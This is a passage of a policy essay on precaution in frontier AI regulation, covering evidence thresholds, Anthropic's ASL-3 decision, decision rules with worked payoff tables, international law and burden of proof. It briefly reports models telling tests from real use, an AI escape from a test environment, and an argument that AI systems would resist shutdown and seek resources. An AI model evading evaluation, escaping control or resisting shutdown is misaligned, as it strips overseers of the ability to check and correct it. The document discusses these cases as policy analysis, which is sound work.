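The distinction also changes an old argument about regulating models by size. The 17 academics noted that no solid evidence supports the amounts of computing power that the EU and the United States had used to decide which models their rules cover. A badly placed cut-off would be a serious defect in a ban, but Casper and colleagues answer that the worst result in a registration duty is that some company does unnecessary paperwork.

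The formula given earlier does not directly apply to disclosure rules, because filing a form does not itself prevent harm. Disclosure helps people make better-informed decisions later, which can justify a small burden even if the danger turns out not to exist. SB 1047 would have combined both kinds of rule by requiring developers to publish safety protocols and to be able to shut down their models. A single evidence threshold for the whole bill would therefore have been too high for the publication requirement or too low for the shutdown requirement.

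Developers might object that 15 sets of duties are too burdensome in combination. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to carry out the most burdensome ones, such as risk assessments. This reply is less reassuring for small developers that have made no such promises, but the duties are meant for frontier models, which few small developers can afford to build. Another objection is that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it may, but only if the evidence persuades lawmakers, which is what advocates of evidence-based policy want.

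The two camps are closer on evidence-gathering than their titles suggest. The 17 academics supported more transparency, adverse-event reporting and an early-warning system, and thought a registry of capable models might help. prof serious wants an observatory with access to companies' data, reports of near misses and a direct route to bodies that can quickly restrict a use. An observatory probably could not get the data unless the law required companies to provide it, and such a requirement would be process regulation.

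They still disagree about substantive rules for harms that may come without warning. An observatory works if near misses come first and the authorities can act in time. It works badly for a model whose weights are already public, because nobody can recall the copies. As a partial answer, the 17 academics proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings, such as a specific model capability, to policy responses before anyone knows which findings will come. The newsletter Transformer observed that this strongly resembles the "if-then commitments" in company safety policies, under which a developer must apply safeguard Y if a model can do X. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about whether a model will be able to do X.

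### A broader definition of evidence

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the expert report that California published in June 2025. Its lead writers included the first author of the 2024 paper, but it took a broader view of what counts as evidence. Bommasani and colleagues accept modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. The scientific study of AI lacks the mature methods that allow medical researchers to insist on randomised trials, so they use "evidence" for any systematic analysis that takes account of new scientific knowledge and its context.

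The report's motto is "trust but verify". Companies would publish information about their safety practices, independent evaluators would check it, and whistleblowers and outside researchers would have legal protection. The report neither supports nor opposes any particular bill.

A wider definition of evidence rules out the argument that lawmakers cannot regulate a harm before it has occurred, but it does not by itself lower the threshold for acting. A lawmaker can accept simulations as evidence and still find them unconvincing. In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents. These are mostly process rules, which both camps in the dispute could have supported.

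The same compromise has support among scientists internationally. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the position of policymakers when evidence arrives more slowly than the technology develops. They risk the same two errors. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. The writing group included Bommasani, Casper and Kapoor, who had argued on different sides, and it made no policy recommendations.

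The report's findings also weaken the assumption that waiting will produce better evidence. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so pre-release tests can miss a dangerous ability. Studies of whether AI helps people develop weapons are rare and expensive, and developers often withhold the results because publishing them could be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues could not say whether existing tests overstate or understate the risk.

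*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers from many countries, asks policymakers for "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure from frontier developers". Little dispute therefore remains about process rules. But a developer that follows all of them may still have an ambiguous result when its product is ready for release.

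### Claude Opus 4 and the "zone of ambiguity"

This happened to Anthropic in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the ordinary level, and ASL-3 was the stricter level for models past the weapons threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision to adopt ASL-3 to an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model was far enough below the ASL-3 threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, but it had improved on tasks used as proxies for steps in making a weapon. The company therefore resolved to apply ASL-3 to its next frontier model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. It wanted the safeguards working before its policy required them, and it expected to need practice in running them.

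The tests of Opus 4 then gave further grounds for concern. The model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, including tasks on acquiring a virus. Experts who tried to misuse it had more worrying sessions than before, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside it, showed smaller gains, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

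Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as a "precautionary measure", before establishing whether the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. It continued to evaluate whether the model needed ASL-3, but ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

This was a respectable decision by the standard of the Pfizer case. Anthropic had assessed a specific danger, and several kinds of test pointed in the same direction. The best sign that evidence mattered is that Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 differently, since a company acting on conjecture would have had no reason to distinguish the two models.

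The measure was also a small burden compared with the harm it was meant to prevent. The filters at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic expected them to block legitimate questions in a narrow range of traffic. They required a moderate amount of extra computing, and vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. The company later described the overall cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. If the concern had proved unfounded, the filters would have done little more than inconvenience some biologists, so weak evidence from the tests was enough to justify them, though it would not have justified cancelling the model.

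Nine months later the uncertainty remained. In a post about a new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company had supported did not settle the question either.

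Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a public event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry, which was one reason it rewrote the policy. A company can impose a light safeguard on itself on suspicion alone, but to impose burdens on others it needs evidence that they will accept, and they have a strong incentive to ask for more.

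Casper and colleagues face this difficulty too. Anthropic had done much of what they recommend, including internal assessments, outside testing and a published account, and it still could not say whether its model had crossed the threshold. Process rules might have shown whether other developers were getting the same results, which one company's tests cannot show. But they could not have supplied a record of the relevant attacks, because nobody had yet attempted them.

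### OpenAI's "High" classification

Anthropic applied the safeguards to Opus 4 without deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI had a similar doubt about ChatGPT agent and classified it as "High" as a precaution. Both companies treated doubt about a severe harm as enough reason to apply safeguards, but not to stop the release. OpenAI gave its next flagship model, GPT-5, the same precautionary classification in August 2025.

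More capable models have not removed the uncertainty. Anthropic still could not say confidently whether Claude Mythos 5.1 was above or below the lower threshold, and by November 2026 the open question was about the higher threshold, which covers models that could replace rare experts.

The US government has restricted access to models to get evidence. *AISN #77*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over national security concerns about the models' hacking abilities. A limited preview is a substantive rule, since it controls who may use the product, but a short one is far less burdensome than a ban and gives testers time to work.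 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 2026.

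## Choosing when the probability of disaster is unknown

A developer with an ambiguous test result can release its model, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. Comparing the expected values of these options requires a reliable probability of disaster, which nobody has. Regulators face the same problem. Cost-benefit analysis has been central to American rule-making since 1981, but according to Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), it suits harms whose probabilities analysts can quantify with reasonable confidence, and decision science has no agreed method for catastrophes whose probabilities they cannot quantify that way.

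Some decision rules need no probabilities. The two that matter most for precaution are maximin and minimax regret, which can lead to different choices.

### Three rules and one table

The payoffs in this example are illustrative. They represent society's gains and losses from a new model, in arbitrary units, compared with not releasing it.

| Option | Payoff if harmless | Payoff if dangerous | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
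|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 8 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Maximin picks withholding, because its worst payoff, 0, is the highest of the three.

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the highest payoff available in the circumstances minus the option's own payoff. If the model is harmless, plain release has the highest payoff, 10, so release with safeguards has a regret of 2 and withholding has a regret of 10. If the model is dangerous, withholding has the highest payoff, so release with safeguards has a regret of 5 and plain release has a regret of 1,000. The rule therefore picks release with safeguards, whose largest regret is 5.

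Expected value needs a probability of danger, *p*. The three options are then worth:

- release: 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 10 − 1,010*p*
- release with safeguards: 8(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 8 − 13*p*
- withhold: 0

Safeguards beat plain release when *p* is above 2/997, or about 0.2%, and they beat withholding when *p* is below 8/13, or about 61.5%. In this example, someone who puts *p* at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should both choose safeguards, even though they have very different views of AI.

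A rough range can therefore settle a decision when no single number is available. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this "bounded uncertainty" and gives the example of a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt the rule even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits will fall. The method fails when the range includes both large losses and large gains. In the table, it would fail for someone who could not rule out either 0.01% or 90%.

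The result also depends on how well the safeguards work:

| Payoff of safeguards if the model is dangerous | Probabilities of danger at which safeguards have the highest expected value | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.2% to 61.5% | Safeguards |
| −50 | 0.2% to 13.8% | Withhold |
| −500 | 0.4% to 1.6% | Withhold |
| −800 | None | Withhold |

In the last row, safeguards give up a fifth of the benefit and prevent only a fifth of the harm. Releasing with them is then a scaled-down version of plain release, so it is never the best option, whatever the value of *p*. With safeguards this weak, the decision again depends on an estimate of *p* that nobody can supply. Testing the safeguards may therefore do more to settle a release decision than further testing the model's dangers.

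The Principle of Insufficient Reason is one way to produce a probability without evidence. It treats possibilities as equally likely if nothing is known about their probabilities. Sunstein considers it essentially arbitrary, and the first table shows why. If the possibilities are "harmless" and "dangerous", each gets 50%, and safeguards are the best option, with an expected value of 1.5. But for the same model, an analyst might instead list "harmless", "helps someone build a weapon" and "escapes control". If the last two have the same payoffs as "dangerous", the probability of danger rises to two-thirds and the expected value of safeguards falls to −0.67, which is worse than withholding.

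Philosophers disagree about which rule counts as precautionary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying and a chemical that might save it. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water (a loss of 5), but the death of the lake would be worse (a loss of 12). Under maximin, the lake should not be treated, because the treatment might fail and leave both losses. Minimax regret supports treatment, because treating the lake needlessly would cost 5, while failing to treat it when treatment would have worked would cost a net 7. Hansson defends maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to missed benefits. They also favour measures that are useful even if the feared harm never comes. In AI, securing a model's weights against theft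 would be such a measure, since it protects a harmless model from competitors as well as a dangerous one from terrorists.

### When maximin is reasonable

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. Even if releasing the model with safeguards earned 8 million instead of 8 when the model was harmless, under maximin the developer would still withhold the model. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on work by John Rawls, therefore limits the rule to special circumstances. Gardiner imagines a choice between one option that leads to either $100 or being shot and another that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, most people would take the second option, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

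Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle applies maximin when four conditions hold:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The alternatives that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

The claim that AI risks lack reliable probabilities is most plausible for the largest harms. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. Some economists deny that such uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know the odds. He concedes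 that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, because officials can usually defend at least a range. A developer that could defend a range of 1% to 50% for a particular model would not need maximin to choose from the first table.

The condition about gains is the most disputed. Gardiner thought that climate change met it, because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein finds this implausible, and argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Whether the condition is met depends largely on the precaution. In the table, safeguards give up 2 of the 10 units of benefit, which most people would accept to avoid a loss of 1,000. Withholding gives up all 10 and avoids only 5 more units of loss than safeguards do. Gardiner's condition therefore supports rejecting plain release, but it does not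 support the maximin choice of withholding over good safeguards.

The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to hold when an outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Human extinction might qualify, but on this reading the condition adds little to the requirement that the outcome be unacceptable. It is also harder to apply when the gains are lives saved, as they would be if AI sped up medical research.

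Extinction and a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 are clearly unacceptable outcomes. But the option that maximin selects must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a single company often cannot guarantee one. The payoff for withholding a model is 0 only if nobody else releases an equally dangerous one. If a competitor does so a month later, the company that held back has given up the benefits of release without preventing the harm. Governments acting together could come closer to guaranteeing an acceptable minimum, so an international agreement can meet this condition more easily than a company's release decision can.

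Requiring threats to be realistic excludes pure conjecture, as the Pfizer test does. The bioethicist David Resnik judges plausibility by scientific criteria, such as whether a hypothesis is coherent and has precedents, and stresses that a plausible threat may still be extremely improbable. AI help with biological weapons meets this standard. Loss of control over an AI system has a mechanism and a small precedent, since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. Human extinction would require far more than that incident, and the case that it could happen rests mainly on argument.

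The four conditions therefore support using maximin to reject the release, without safeguards, of a model that might cause a catastrophe. They support a ban only if safeguards are poor or the lost benefits matter little. *There is no core to precaution*, a 2009 paper in the *Review Journal of Political Philosophy*, doubts that any single rule can capture precaution, and offers several precautionary practices from navigation as a better guide to people's intuitions. AI developers also combine several practices, such as filters, staged release and security controls, and no single decision rule explains them all.

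### Sunstein's objection to strong precaution

Sunstein's best-known criticism, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), rejects the strong form of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". If a regulator must avoid every step that creates a risk of harm, the principle forbids action, inaction and everything in between. For example, the regulator may not approve a new drug that could have side effects, but it may not block the drug either, because patients could die without it.

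Sunstein attributes the precautionary principle's appeal to habits of thought that make people overlook one side of the choice. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice the damage a technology might do and overlook the benefits they would forgo without it. They tend to think of nature as benign and of new technologies as dangerous. They worry most about hazards that come easily to mind, focus on bad outcomes without considering how likely they are, and neglect the side effects of regulation. These habits could exaggerate the case for restricting AI, since the victims of a disaster caused by a model would be visible, unlike those of a delayed cure. But the same habits could lead people to neglect an unprecedented catastrophe, because nobody remembers anything like it.

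Defenders of precaution have several replies. The simplest is that the objection applies to the Wingspread Statement but not to the weak form of the precautionary principle, which forbids no action.

Another reply is that the dangers on the two sides are often unequal. *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, a blog post on offshore drilling by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, contrasts the possible permanent loss of fisheries in the Gulf of Mexico with oil-industry profits. It accepts that regulators must also weigh the risks of the alternatives, but denies that these are always equivalent. This is a good answer when a precaution costs only money, but a weaker one when the precaution could lead to deaths, as a long delay to medical AI might.

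A third reply distinguishes the risks that people accept from those that others impose on them. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) uses an example from earlier philosophers. Playing Russian roulette with your own head may sometimes be reasonable, but playing it with the head of someone who has not agreed is wrong, even if the chance of death is one in many millions. AI developers likewise expose billions of people to risks that those people never accepted.

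Applied strictly, the roulette argument would forbid driving past a pedestrian. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar instead defend precaution as a political norm for societies that want to avoid such risks while also pursuing other goals. This version is more workable, but it does not fully answer Sunstein, because patients who would have benefited from a restricted technology did not consent to the restriction either. The reply is most convincing to people who think harming someone is worse than failing to help.

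### The anti-catastrophe principle

In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), Sunstein proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases, regulators might do best to follow maximin and eliminate the worst of the worst cases. He gave two further reasons for a similar principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and politicians may delay without justification when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later.

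Cass Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that when regulators do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. Keeping a model's weights private preserves such an option.

By 2024, Sunstein had narrowed the case for maximin further. He argued that regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities if they can judge roughly how much better or worse one outcome is than another. For example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cause a net loss of $10 million. Regulators following maximin would ban it, but Sunstein would not if the $10 million loss were not serious.

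In the first table, his test clearly favors safeguards, without any estimate of *p*. It rules out plain release because the worst case is 200 times as bad as with safeguards, which give up only a fifth of the benefit. Withholding would avoid a possible loss of 5 but give up a possible gain of 8, which is not a strong case for maximin.

Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would give up any gain for a slightly better worst case. Sunstein replies that this objection assumes known probabilities, when here they are unknown by definition. A more practical problem is that a society facing 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend so much to eliminate even one that it has nothing left for serious hazards with a 90% chance of occurring.

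*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) proposes a compromise that gives the worst case extra weight but not all of it. A simple rule of this kind gives each option's worst payoff a weight *w* and its best payoff a weight of 1 − *w*. In the table, the arithmetic is the same as for expected value, with *w* in place of *p*. A decision-maker using this rule would therefore choose safeguards over withholding the model unless *w* exceeded about 61%.

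### Very small probabilities of very large losses

If a loss is vast enough, even a tiny probability of it can justify anything. This objection, raised earlier against the evidence threshold, also applies to choosing by expected value. If the loss from releasing a dangerous model were a trillion units instead of 1,000, withholding would beat plain release whenever the probability of danger exceeded about one in 100 billion. The objection applies even more strongly to maximin, which ignores the probability altogether.

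Gardiner answers that unrealistic threats do not count. This rules out the most far-fetched scenarios, but someone must still decide which threats are realistic. Steel's consistency requirement also helps, because an equally remote chance that the model would prevent extinction counts against withholding it.

People who worry about AI usually reject the premise that the probability is so small. In a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, over a third thought that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey records opinions, and someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe may still think it unlikely. But it shows that many respondents take the possibility seriously, so the objection is stronger against claims that any non-zero risk justifies precautions than against claims that the risk is substantial. The ruin argument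 also gives weight to small probabilities, but only if people face the danger repeatedly.

### Does international law already require states to act?

So far the choice has been a matter of judgement. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that for the risk of human extinction it is also a matter of law. Their argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Many experts think that AI could cause human extinction. Scientists do not agree on the probability, but it is not zero.
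2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible damage.
3. This is a general principle of international law, and it applies to dangerous technologies as well as the environment.
4. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life also requires states to protect people from uncertain but grave threats, including threats from private companies and threats that cross borders.
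6. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

A nonzero probability of disaster is too weak a basis for a legal duty, since almost any imaginable disaster has one. Druzin and colleagues could use a better standard from a 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which required precaution where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". They also describe a mechanism for disaster, in which an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed.

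The principle's legal status is less secure. Customary international law consists of rules that states follow consistently because they believe the law requires it, and it generally binds even states that have signed no relevant treaty. Many environmental treaties include the precautionary principle, but the 2011 opinion found only "a trend towards" making it customary law. In 2006, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. Druzin and colleagues, who report the panel's view in a footnote, acknowledge that the principle's exact meaning remains unclear. A state could therefore accept the principle as law and still deny that it requires any particular action.

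The case for extending the principle to AI is weaker still. Druzin and colleagues point out that the principle has spread to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, that an EU court has applied it to health and consumer safety, and that the Rio Declaration put human beings at the centre of its concerns. But EU case law does not bind countries outside the EU, and the treaties bind only the states that joined them. In a 1998 dispute over hormone-treated beef, the WTO's Appellate Body said that the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation" outside environmental law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law the principle covered only the environment.

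The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is also some evidence against the idea that states already believe they have a duty to prevent extinction by AI. Druzin and colleagues call it the first binding international treaty on AI risks and complain that it doesn't specifically address extinction. The treaty would have been an obvious place for states to acknowledge such a duty.

The argument from the right to life is stronger because it can rely on existing human rights treaties. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of them, says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody has yet died. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to protect people from dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near homes. But those dangers were familiar, whereas Druzin and colleagues themselves place extinction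 by AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. When the Committee explicitly endorses precaution, it is discussing environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development.

AI has been compared with climate change in the early 1990s, when climate science was less settled than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators in 1991 that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison is a good argument for creating a duty to regulate AI, but it does not show that states have already accepted one.

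Druzin and colleagues cite Sunstein's anti-catastrophe principle to answer critics who think the benefits of AI outweigh a speculative danger. Sunstein's 2005 version of the principle supports this answer fairly well, but his 2024 version is less helpful because he asks regulators to consider roughly what they would lose by avoiding the worst case.

International law gives better support to two weaker conclusions. The first is that states may restrict AI before the evidence is complete. In a 2001 case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government defending a health measure against a trade complaint could rely in good faith on qualified scientists who held a minority view. The second is that states should investigate grave risks and share what they find. The law of the sea tribunal ordered something similar in 2001, after Ireland objected to a British nuclear fuel plant.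 It held that "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks.

Even if all six steps were sound, governments could meet the duty in many ways, and Druzin and colleagues do not say what form regulation should take. A government could argue that a disclosure law like California's SB 53, which covers models that evade their developers' control, is enough.

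## Who must prove safety, and which measures are proportionate

When nobody can show whether a model is dangerous, the decision goes against whoever has the burden of proof. Even a clear legal duty to regulate AI would not settle who that is. A government or company that decides to act must then choose a measure. A measure is proportionate if it fits the threat and no milder measure would protect as well.

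### The burden of proof and the amount of proof

Who must supply the evidence and how much they must supply are separate questions, though people often confuse them. The accuser has the burden of proof in both criminal trials and civil lawsuits, but a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence.

Suppose a society wants to restrict any model that has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If everyone agreed on the probability, it would make no difference whether the government had to prove that it was above 1% or the developer had to prove that it was not. But if the tests are consistent with anything from 0.5% to 20%, neither side can prove its case, and the model is released only if the burden of proof is on the government. The wider the range, the more often the burden decides the outcome, and for severe AI harms the range is usually very wide.

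The burden of proof also affects how much evidence gets produced. A developer that is allowed to release its model unless someone proves it dangerous has little reason to pay for an eight-week laboratory trial.

### Four ways to allocate the burden

| Allocation | What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The government must show danger | The model stays available | The blocking power in Anthropic's draft bill |
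| The developer must disclose | The model stays available, but outsiders can examine the developer's reasoning | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| The developer must argue that the model is safe | The developer should hold the model back, but may be the judge of its own argument | The EU code of practice |
| The developer needs a licence | The model stays off the market | Medicines |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure, so a developer does not need anyone's permission to release a model. A developer with an unconvincing safety argument can therefore still release one, at some risk to its reputation.

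The EU AI Act assigns the burden of proof differently for different uses and systems. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, whatever evidence the provider offers. Providers of high-risk systems must show before sale that their systems meet the Act's requirements, though they usually do the assessment themselves. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has high-impact capabilities, which bring extra duties. Those duties apply unless the provider shows that its model is an exception.

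Providers of the most advanced models can meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice. *AI Act Documents* describes the code's safety chapter as one way of complying with the Act. A company that signs this chapter agrees to proceed only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and to explain its judgement to the EU's AI Office. This resembles a licence without advance approval, though the European Commission can later require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

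### The bill Anthropic circulated

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's conditions for blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above California's thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

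The draft would place this burden on the government and make it heavy. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

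The word "imminent" causes the most trouble from a precautionary point of view. If a developer planned to publish the weights of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, a court might find no imminent harm because an attack could be years away. By the time an attack was imminent, nobody could recall the published copies of the weights.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to urgent cases in workplace and chemical safety. Mowshowitz replied that a court in a workplace-safety case can issue a temporary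 order without first notifying the employer, and argued that the government should likewise be able to block a model before arguing the case. He said officials had already done this informally with Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a formal power subject to quick challenge in court would be an improvement.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if longer orders require more proof. Blocking a harmless model for a week does far less damage than blocking it permanently, so fairly weak evidence could justify a week-long order, and the government would need stronger evidence to extend it. Fear of abuse is a better reason for short orders and fast appeals than for demanding proof of an imminent catastrophe on the first day.

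Much of the government's evidence would come from independent evaluators. The developer could pay them, but the fee could not depend on their findings. They would have to report any imminent danger to the department within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require evaluators to meet standards and hold licences, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects such auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If he is right, the government would have to meet a heavy burden of proof with poor evidence.

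Hashim does say the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws.

### Can a developer prove that a model is safe?

Developers are the obvious candidates to prove safety because they have the model, the training records and the staff who know where to look for problems. They also profit from the release, while the public bears much of the risk. If developers must supply the evidence, delays cost them money, so they have a reason to test early.

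A common objection is that nobody can prove safety, because no finite set of tests can rule out every way of doing harm. For example, suppose testers make *n* independent attempts to get dangerous help from a model and every attempt fails. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million failed attempts. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack they had tried, and a model that recognises tests might behave differently outside them.

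The objection defeats any rule that requires proof of zero risk, but a rule can require less. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using their models or stealing the weights. That argument can draw on test results, the strength of the filters, the speed of detection and the security of the weights. Engineers in other dangerous industries make similar arguments, called safety cases, without claiming that accidents are impossible.

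A harder problem is who decides whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and thinks third parties should probably judge which arguments are adequate. Reversing the burden of proof changes little if developers judge their own cases, but a regulator would need experts who could earn far more at the companies they are checking.

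A strict burden of proof could also make developers less honest about the evidence. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that its old policy had this effect. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. Independent testers reduce this problem, provided the developer cannot choose lenient ones.

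Large companies can absorb the cost of a long safety case more easily than small ones, so requiring one from every developer could protect the market leaders from competition. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work and allowing one analysis to cover a broad category of models. But exempting developers based on size alone would be risky, because a small company can publish a dangerous model too.

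On balance, there are good reasons to reverse the burden of proof for frontier models that might cause a catastrophe, where the evidence is ambiguous and the developer controls most of it. There is little reason to do so for ordinary software, where mistakes are easy to correct and preparing a safety case could take more work than the harm it prevents would justify.

### From monitoring to a ban

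Precautionary measures range from keeping watch on a system to forbidding it, and several of them can apply to the same model.

Monitoring and incident reporting restrict almost nothing, but a report cannot undo the first serious failure. Outside evaluation goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The team would check training processes as well as finished models.

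Safeguards on use, such as filters, block some requests but leave the product available. Restricted access limits who may use the full version, as when Anthropic offers Mythos only to approved organisations. It can also create risks, since a hospital's security team may need the same hacking skills as an attacker to find flaws first. A staged release starts with a small group and widens as evidence comes in. This limits early damage, but only if someone studies the first users and the developer is willing to stop.

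Delays restrict development itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up.

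A general pause on AI development would go much further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are great. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a pause would postpone such cures along with the dangers. In the September essay, however, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. A delay without a research plan may therefore only postpone the same decision.

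A ban, the most restrictive measure, needs no monitoring of how people use the product, because nobody may use it lawfully. It also gives up all the benefits and pushes determined users towards suppliers outside the law's reach.

### The proportionality test applied to model weights

EU courts test proportionality by asking whether a measure is suitable for its aim, whether a less burdensome measure would work as well, and whether the disadvantages are out of proportion to the aim. They usually give authorities wide discretion in complex technical matters.

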